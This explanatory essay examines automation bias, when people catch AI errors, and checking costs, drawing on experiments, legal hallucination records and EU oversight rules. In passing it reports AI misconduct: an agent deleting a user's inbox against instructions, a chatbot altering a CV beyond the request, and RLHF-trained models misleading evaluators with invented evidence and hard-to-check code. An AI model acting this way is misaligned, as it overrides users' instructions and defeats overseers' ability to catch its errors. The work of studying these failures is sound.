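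That study took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal about childcare benefits. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials wrongly accused many families, most of them with dual nationality. A third of the civil servants named the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, not a significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think the scandal, rather than a general distrust of machines, explains the result.

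The second study also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. When the name was Moroccan, 12.3% of participants followed the score, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. This bias was no stronger when the score came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants. Among the civil servants the difference was reversed, with 5.0% following the score when the name was Moroccan and 8.3% when it was Dutch.

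These studies are good evidence that the word "algorithm" doesn't make people ignore other evidence in front of them. They are weaker evidence of how people treat a machine's mistakes, because the teachers were invented and there was no right answer. A board member who believed the score was 95% accurate could reasonably have followed it. The written evaluation was also in the same table as the score, so participants could see the conflict without looking for it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that pilots and hospital staff work daily with systems that are usually right, while their participants had no such experience. They expect that deference could grow as officials get used to reliable tools.

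### When people give an algorithm more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on identical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants moved 30% of the way.

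People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's on less mathematical questions. When they predicted how high songs would place in the American charts, the weight of advice was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. When they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to forecast the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

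The advice in these experiments was mostly good, so moving further towards it usually made people more accurate. If people gave the same weights to bad advice, they would make larger errors when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Someone who correctly guessed 164 pounds and then saw advice of 204 would change their answer to 182 if told the advice came from an algorithm, and to 176 if told it came from other people. The experiments didn't test this directly, and people may well discount a figure that looks wrong to them.

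The human adviser in most of these comparisons was another participant or a group of them. These were strangers with no special knowledge, unlike the experienced radiologist in the X-ray experiment.

In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would decide their bonus on a question about airline passengers. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own.

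Logg and colleagues compared how 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals used advice when making four estimates, two of them about international politics. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from the algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they had ignored advice that was mostly sound. Ignoring it would presumably have protected them if it had been mostly wrong.

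### After people see a machine make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how finding out that a machine was wrong affects people's trust in it. In their first experiment, 361 people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

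Before the paid part of the task, some participants saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

The model was far from perfect but more accurate than the participants. In the practice round, its predictions were off by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants who made predictions alongside it. Participants would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by choosing themselves. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't.

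Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

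Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when the model's advantage was much larger. In two experiments on ranking American states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. The pattern also held when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

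This is in a sense the opposite of over-trust, since people abandoned the better source. But participants learned the right answer after every practice prediction, and the harsher standard for machines protects people only when they notice the errors. A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong, in which case the mistake won't lower their trust.

How strongly people react also depends on the setting. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who saw an AI tool fail five times out of ten bid only slightly less for it than people who saw it fail once. The experiment had no human alternative, so it can't show whether participants would have been more forgiving of a person.

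### Ratings of medical advice

People also seem to distrust AI in medicine before they have seen it make a mistake. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis and colleagues ran two studies in which a total of 2,280 people read scenarios of patients receiving medical advice. The advice was identical, but the stated source was an AI system, a human physician, or a physician working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when AI was involved, even alongside a physician, and were less willing to follow it.

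The comparison by Reis and colleagues is well controlled, but it concerns what people say about advice given to a patient in a story. Such ratings may not predict behaviour, since the radiologists who rated AI advice lower followed it anyway. Someone who is ill at night and reading a chatbot's answer is also in a different position from someone comparing imaginary advisers. The findings are evidence of a prejudice against AI in medicine, but not that patients catch more of its mistakes.

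### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in who the human adviser was, what participants had to do, and what they already knew about the machine.

| Experiment | Human alternative | What was measured | Effect of the machine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Experienced radiologist | Diagnoses | None found |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Consultants | Choice of teacher | None found in two studies, less reliance in the third |
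| Logg and colleagues | Mostly other participants | Change in an estimate | More reliance |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Oneself or another participant | Choice of forecaster | Less reliance after seeing the model's results |
| Reis and colleagues | Physician | Ratings and stated willingness | Less reliance |

Whether people trust a machine's advice more than a person's depends a good deal on who the person is. Most people rate an algorithm above a random stranger, which is reasonable. The algorithm loses this advantage when the alternative is a radiologist or a consultant, and for medical advice people say they prefer the physician.

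Whether participants had seen the algorithm err explains the apparent conflict between Logg and colleagues and Dietvorst and colleagues. In Logg's experiments, participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record. In Dietvorst's, participants who hadn't seen the model's results also preferred it to human judgement or had no clear preference, and participants became averse to it only after seeing it perform. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite Dietvorst's paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, which is not what it found.

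The findings on experts are harder to reconcile. The national security professionals ignored nearly all advice, while many radiologists followed wrong advice whether it was labeled as coming from a machine or a person. One possible reason is that the professionals had to commit to an estimate before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggested diagnosis along with the X-ray. The professionals were also forecasting events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, so they may have thought an outside opinion was not very useful.

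This account was developed after the results were known, and no single experiment has varied all these factors at once. All of the experiments except the study by Reis and colleagues also came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer was mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People may react differently to a system that writes like a person and discusses their symptoms.

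### A trial with ChatGPT

A more recent trial did use a language model, and researchers disagree about what it shows. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report how 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

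Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, for evidence on both sides, and for sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

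Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed recommendations induced automation bias, which lowered performance. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the result resembles the known effect of inaccurate information on reasoning. In their view, a physician who gets a false lead from a textbook or a colleague may go wrong in much the same way.

The trial can't show whether physicians follow a model's mistakes more than a person's, because both groups received advice from the same model and nobody received the same errors from a person. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), had already defined a larger gap between the two groups' scores as stronger automation bias, but the trial would have produced such a gap even if physicians trusted the model as much as they trust each other.

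The study also had no group without advice, so it is hard to tell how much harm the errors did. Only half of the cases in the flawed group contained errors. If the other half went equally well in both groups, the whole 14-point difference came from the three cases with errors, and the gap on those was about 28 points. Physicians with good advice averaged about 85%, so those with wrong advice would have scored about 57% on the three cases. If physicians working alone would have scored 75%, the wrong advice lowered their scores by 18 points, and the other 10 points of the gap are help they didn't get. If they would have scored 57% alone, the wrong advice did no harm.

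A rough comparison with the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the reply. By the same reasoning, the flawed recommendations in the trial lowered the share of correct top diagnoses on the affected cases by about 29 points, or 37 after adjustment. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 38 to 40 points compared with right advice, and it made no significant difference whether physicians thought a radiologist had written it. The tasks and the physicians were different, so the similar size may be a coincidence. But a drop as large as the trial's doesn't require any special trust in machines.

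The trial showed that physicians with training in AI, who were free to ignore the model, did worse when its recommendations contained errors than when they were error-free. Acting on an erroneous recommendation is a commission error whatever the cause, and hospitals have reason to worry about it. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that the result doesn't isolate the effect of the advice coming from a machine, but the resemblance they point to doesn't prove that errors from a human source would have harmed the physicians' performance as much.

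Whether physicians follow a machine's mistake more than a person's affects what a hospital should do. If they trust the model too much because it is a machine, a well-timed prompt to doubt it might help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested such prompts in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. If false information misleads physicians whatever its source, a hospital could benefit more from checks that also cover colleagues' suggestions.

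### What changing the label leaves out

Even a perfect test of labels would miss some differences between a language model and a colleague. The model writes fluently and at length, and can give reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident, fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested this directly. Anderl and colleagues found that a conversational format makes information seem more credible, which is consistent with this idea, though their finding concerns the format and not the source.

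The way advice is delivered may also affect whether people follow it. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and that the two then discuss it. Automated advice may appear before the physician has formed a view. They also wrote in 2021 that automated advice typically allowed no discussion and gave no sign of uncertainty. Physicians can now question a chatbot's answer, but whether this exposes more errors or produces more arguments for them needs separate testing.

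An experiment could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Researchers would put the same questions to a language model and to human advisers, keep the wrong answers, and show each one to some participants with its true label and to others with the opposite label. Suppose people followed 40% of the wrong human answers and 55% of the wrong model answers, whichever label they saw. The label would then have no effect, but people would still follow the model's mistakes more often because of how they were written. An experiment like the one on X-rays would find no difference, because people wrote all the advice in it.

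The researchers would also have to match the mistakes for difficulty. If the model's mistakes were about rare diseases and the human mistakes were about common ones, participants might follow the model's more often only because they knew less about rare diseases.

Finally, a model is much easier to consult than a colleague. Suppose both are wrong 5% of the time and a physician follows 40% of their wrong answers. If the physician asks a colleague five questions a week, they will make 5 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.1 mistakes a week, or about one every ten weeks. If they ask the model 50 questions a week, they will make about one mistake a week, even though they trust the model no more than the colleague. They would also get 47 or 48 right answers a week from the model, many of them to questions they would never have asked a colleague.

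## What makes an error undetectable

A physician who follows one wrong answer a week from a model will find out about only some of those mistakes. Whether a mistake is noticed depends on both the mistake and who is looking at it.

Investor.bg, a Bulgarian news site citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that when Vanessa Culver asked Claude to add keywords to the top of her CV, it also made other changes. It changed her university from City University of Seattle to the University of Washington, deleted her master's degree and altered the chronology of several jobs. Culver could spot these changes by reading the page, but a recruiter would have seen an ordinary CV. A recruiter who asked for proof of the degree would discover the wrong university, but would have no reason to ask about a master's degree that wasn't listed.

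Whether an error can be detected depends on who has to detect it. The recruiter lacked information that Culver had, and other checkers lack knowledge or time.

### How errors come to light

People and machines both make errors that readers notice at once and errors that nobody ever discovers.

| How the error comes to light | A person's error | A machine's error |
|---|---|---|
| On reading | A colleague dates a letter 31 June | A model puts the wrong surname on the user's own document |
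| Through an independent check that the reader can afford | A nurse misplaces a decimal point in a dose | A chatbot invents a court case |
| Only through the outcome | A doctor chooses an antibiotic that the infection resists | Software forecasts too little demand, and a shop runs out of stock |
| Never | A manager rejects an applicant who would have done the job well | Software ranks that applicant too low for an interview |

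Vidya Narayanan, who co-founded a company that develops AI agents, spent an hour and a half working through ideas with Claude and then asked for a summary. The summary named its author as Vidya Plainfield. Narayanan noticed the wrong surname because she knows her own name, but a stranger would have had to look it up.

The doctor and the shop can't find their errors in time. A doctor often has to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and can then judge the choice only by whether the patient gets better. That outcome comes too late to help the patient, but it can improve the next decision. It is still an unreliable guide, because some patients recover despite the wrong drug.

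A firm can discover that it hired the wrong person, but not that it rejected a good applicant. Suppose software recommends 10 of 200 applicants, and the firm hires them all. If three do badly, the firm learns of three errors, but it doesn't learn how many of the 190 rejected applicants would have done well. If it adjusts the software after every bad hire, the software will probably get stricter and reject more good applicants, while the firm's records show an improvement. To learn about wrongful rejections, the firm would have to hire a few low-ranked applicants at random.

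A human manager who reads every application has the same blind spot. Stein adds that a manager who reads only the software's summaries gradually becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. An error that the manager would once have noticed when reading an application can then go undetected.

### The clues that fluent text removes

People use signs such as a pause before an answer to decide whether to check what a colleague tells them. Clumsy wording is another sign, because people writing outside their own field often misuse its terms and tend to get facts wrong too. Colleagues also learn each other's weak spots, so staff on a ward may double-check one nurse's arithmetic and another's handwriting.

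These clues are far from perfect, since some people are confident and eloquent even when they are wrong. But most of the clues are missing from a language model's output, because the prose is usually just as good when the facts are wrong.

A model's weak spots are also harder to learn, because they change. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarizes a report in *Nature* on researchers who retested 50 published quirks of language models on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared in the newer models, after about 16 months on average. The analysis has not been peer reviewed. If it is right, what a user learns about a model's mistakes goes out of date quickly, while a colleague who was bad at arithmetic last year is probably still bad at it.

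Invented detail can also mislead someone who has already noticed that something is wrong. Investor.bg reports that a chatbot based on Google's Gemini told Chad Olson about a family gathering in his calendar that he didn't remember adding. When he asked about his recent emails, it described messages from a woman he had never heard of, who wanted him to buy Captain Morgan rum and Fireball whisky. He asked which account the messages came from, and the chatbot gave an address that wasn't his. Olson concluded that he was seeing a stranger's mail and tried to report a privacy breach. Google later found that the account was inactive and that the senders of the messages didn't exist.

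Olson was alert and asked a sensible question, but he reached the wrong explanation. Brand names in a shopping request normally mean that somebody wrote the request.

### Training on human approval

Developers may make wrong answers more convincing without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so the training rewards confidence.

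Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human feedback makes its errors harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could read the story. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

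The training barely changed how often the models were right. But on items the models got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators caught fewer of the errors afterwards.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |
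| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the programs could pass these while failing harder ones.

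Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found serious faults, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the model received only the first few hundred. In 86% to 88% of cases, that wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good, whether or not it was true.

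Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story questions using general chatbot ratings. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the original result.

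They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three versions. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. The experiment still supports the narrower finding that when training rewards persuasion and the model has no means of finding the truth, its wrong answers can become much harder for people to catch. It is weak evidence about whether ordinary training has this effect, or how large it is.

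Other work suggests that the incentive matters in more normal conditions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that feedback training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. The training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The study did not measure whether people caught fewer errors. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. A consultant whose fees depend on pleasing clients has a similar incentive.

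### When accuracy rises

If people check a machine's outputs less as it becomes more accurate, the number of uncaught errors can rise. The formula N × e × (1 − d) shows when this happens, where N is the number of outputs, e is the error rate and d is the share of errors that people catch. The rates below are illustrative.

| Error rate, e | Share of errors caught, d | Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs |
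|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 |
| 4% | 30% | 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.70 = 28 |
| 1% | 5% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 9.5 |

In this example, cutting the error rate from 10% to 4% lets more errors through, because people go from catching 80% of errors to catching less than a third. At the 10% rate they miss 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and at 4% they would have to catch half the errors to miss no more than that. At 1% they catch almost nothing, but there are only ten errors to miss. Below 2%, fewer than 20 errors would get through even if nobody checked.

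Pratik Verma, who runs a company that helps people use AI tools, told the Wall Street Journal that a tool that is always wrong is easy to distrust, and that the greatest danger comes from one that is mostly right. His claim holds for the middle row of the example but not for the last. The number of errors isn't all that matters, though. The errors a very accurate system still makes may be the hardest to spot, and an organisation that no longer expects errors may have nobody ready to deal with one.

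Whether d falls this steeply depends on how people respond to rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They were looking at every picture, so rarity alone can make people miss things.

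But they still caught 70% of the rare tools, far more than the 5% in the last row of the example. For d to fall that low, people would have to stop looking at most outputs. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found some movement in that direction in an online fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated how good their own information was. So people can put in less effort without trusting the machine too much, and measuring their effort doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little.

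### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less can be a sensible choice. A check is worth making when

e × q × L > c

Here e is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss a check prevents.

If an output has a 2% chance of being wrong, an undetected error costs £500, and a £10 check finds 90% of errors, the check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × £500 = £9. This is less than the check costs, so skipping it is rational. Over 1,000 such outputs, skipping every check means 20 errors and a loss of £10,000. Checking them all costs £10,000 and still misses two errors, which brings the total to £11,000.

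Even a sensible policy therefore lets some errors through, so those errors are not a sign of carelessness. If the loss were £5,000, the check would prevent an average loss of £90 and would be well worth making. A person using one tool should check some answers and accept others, depending on what each is for.

The rule assumes that the person who would do the checking also bears the loss from an error, but often someone else does. An employee who skips a check saves time, while a customer may suffer the loss. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports research finding that service workers didn't validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. L was close to zero for those workers, whatever it was for the customers. Axios also points out that checking can use up the hours the tool saved.

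Users also have to guess the error rate, e, and the share of errors a check will catch, q. Someone who thinks a tool is wrong 0.5% of the time will skip checks that are worth doing at the true rate of 5%. A skim takes little time but may find few of the errors in fluent text. A quick check with a high q is much better, and is possible for some kinds of error.

### Invented court cases

A false legal citation is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a case either exists or doesn't. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023. According to Charlotin's online database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that didn't exist. When their opponent and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had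 also written. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

A copy of a case from the program that invented it doesn't show that the case is real. A check has to use a source that wouldn't repeat the error, and even a good source can fail briefly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how the judge attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research databases, at first included its full text and added links to other invented cases, but they removed the text within days.

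Looking up a case now costs very little. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that looks up one citation at a time, and a service for developers that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. Suppose a lookup takes two minutes of a lawyer's time, worth £5, and finds 95% of invented cases. If an invented case costs the lawyer £4,000, the lookup is worth the money if more than about one citation in 760 is invented. A lawyer who expects only a tenth of invented cases to be discovered might put the average loss at £400, and then the lookup is worth the money only if more than about one citation in 76 is invented.

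In many of the recorded cases, someone else checked. In one South Dakota case, Charlotin notes that the defendants' reply pointed out the fictitious cases. In a Colorado case, the court itself found the invented case. Lawsuits have an unusual advantage in catching errors, because the opponent gains from finding them.

Scientific papers have no such opponent to check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Few readers have a reason to look up a reference, though it is about as easy as looking up a court case.

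Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 court decisions involving hallucinated material by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth quarter had 117 by then. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

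The recent figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more of this autumn's decisions. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over the next six months or so. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, only about 700 of those 879 were decided after 17 May. The rest were probably older decisions that he found later.

The database also can't show how often the error happens. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but never mentioned. As UNC Law Library puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". There is no count of all filings written with AI, so the total gives neither e nor d. A fall in the count could mean that lawyers file fewer false citations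 or that courts have stopped writing about them. The database excludes false citations that people produce without AI, so it can't show whether AI is worse than a careless lawyer.

Other legal errors take more skill, knowledge or resources to catch. Hicks explains that looking up a real case won't show whether it supports the point in the brief. That takes a careful reading. Finding out that a later court has overturned a case usually takes a paid service. If the brief gives up a good argument for no reason, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice, and a client who loses because of it may never find out why.

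The errors that courts see may be getting harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. If new models rarely invent cases but still misread real ones, Charlotin's count could fall while errors take more work to find.

Judges normally check lawyers' work, so fewer people can correct an error in a judge's own order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order from a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a non-existent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of a state law and relied on declarations from people who didn't exist. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool, but called the errors clerical. For a while, the false material had the force of a court order. In October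 2026, on appeal, the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later order in the case and moved the case to another judge.

### A human checker as the remedy

Organisations often answer worries about machine error by promising that a person will review the output. That helps only if the reviewer has the means to find the error and uses them.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers in Greece the information they needed to spot a wrong mark. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that over 1,300 teachers each saw a piece of student work, a checklist showing which parts were right, and a suggested mark of five out of ten, which they believed came from either an AI system or a colleague. The suggested mark was always wrong, because each piece of work deserved either an eight or a two.

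When the suggested mark was too low, the teachers' final marks were 22% further from the right one if they thought the suggestion came from AI rather than a colleague. When the suggested mark was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that people sometimes follow a machine's mistake more than a person's, although the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues didn't find this. The effect was moderate and went in only one direction. The teachers seem to have taken a harsh mark as a sign that the software was rigorous. They also rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it, but this distrust didn't make them better at catching its mistakes. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers.

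In ordinary marking there is no such checklist, and teachers have less time. That could lead them to rely more on the software or to use their own judgement. Pupils could also catch errors, but mainly marks that are too low, since few complain about one that is too high.

Whether people can detect an error depends heavily on what they already know, as a study of skin diagnoses shows. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes how nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Among the public, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points from the same baseline, the explanations would help on average once the AI was right more than 62% of the time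 (21 / 34), but the people they misled would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu, who led the study, suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what they know, while a beginner treats it as part of the evidence. An explanation that helps an expert find an error can therefore keep a beginner from noticing it.

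Experience reduces deference to AI but doesn't remove it. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. That supports asking people to decide first, though doing so didn't fully protect the physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

Warnings can also help if they contain useful information. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 72 physicians with AI training to work through six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole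 gain came from the three cases with errors, the group's scores on those cases were about 15 points higher.

The researchers calculated the ratings by averaging those of three other language models, so the physicians got a second opinion on each recommendation and a hint about where to look, which is much more than a reminder to be careful. The trial can't separate the effect of the hint from that of the general accuracy figure. The method also depends on the other models not making the same error, since a green light on a wrong answer could make a physician less careful than no light would.

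In an earlier experiment on hiring software, *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues compared two simpler messages. They told some participants that the system could make errors and told others that they were responsible for the decision. Only the message about errors, which concerns e in the checking rule, led people to check more. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. The group warned about errors rated its own decisions more highly, but that doesn't show that its decisions were better.

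In some tasks it may be better not to combine human and AI judgements. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same information. Unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, the researchers conclude, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

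European law nevertheless relies on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

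Ben Green criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to the person overseeing it. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that its oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

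The experiments support his demand for evidence more than his pessimism. Some reviewers did catch errors, and Qazi's physicians did better with better information. But the effect of a reviewer varied so much with expertise, timing and even the direction of the error that having a person check the output guarantees very little. Article 14 rightly mentions automation bias, but being aware of the bias won't help a recruiter notice that the software has deleted a master's degree unless the recruiter also has the original CV.

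### When nobody reads the output first

All these remedies assume that someone sees the output before it does harm, but an AI agent can act on its own error immediately. Investor.bg recounts the case of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, who used OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that can send emails and delete files. She published screenshots showing that it had deleted the contents of her inbox against her instructions.

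Yue is the kind of expert who might catch an agent's mistakes, and this one was obvious. But the wrong output was a deletion rather than text, so she couldn't judge it beforehand. For errors like this, d is zero unless the system pauses before it acts or the user interrupts it. A human assistant can also delete the wrong thing, but usually works slowly enough for someone to step in.

The obvious protection is to make the agent ask for approval before it deletes anything. If approval takes five seconds of someone's time at £30 an hour, it costs about 4p. If a wrong deletion loses £500 and the user has a 90% chance of catching it, asking is worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 11,000 is wrong. But a user who has to approve 300 steps a day may soon click without reading. If that cuts the chance of catching a wrong deletion to 5%, asking is worthwhile only if more than one deletion in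 600 is wrong.

It therefore makes sense to ask for approval only before irreversible steps, and to make as many steps as possible reversible. If deleted emails stay in a bin for 30 days, the user has a month to notice they are missing.

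## One error repeated across many decisions

A deleted-items folder protects one user when an AI agent deletes emails by mistake. But thousands of people may use the same agent, and a fault that empties one inbox can empty the others on the same day. The average number of errors may be no higher than if they happened separately, but the harm can be very different when they happen together.

### The same average with a different spread

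Suppose 100 offices each have a 2% chance of a wrong result on any given day. The expected number of wrong offices per day is 100 × 0.02 = 2, whether each office relies on its own clerk or all 100 use one program that fails on 2% of days.

If the clerks' errors are independent, more than five offices are rarely wrong on the same day. With the shared program, no office is wrong on 98% of days and all 100 are wrong on the other 2%. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected number, measures this difference:

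separate clerks: 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96

one program: 0.98 × (0 − 2)² + 0.02 × (100 − 2)² = 196

Most real cases lie somewhere between the two. The general form is

variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

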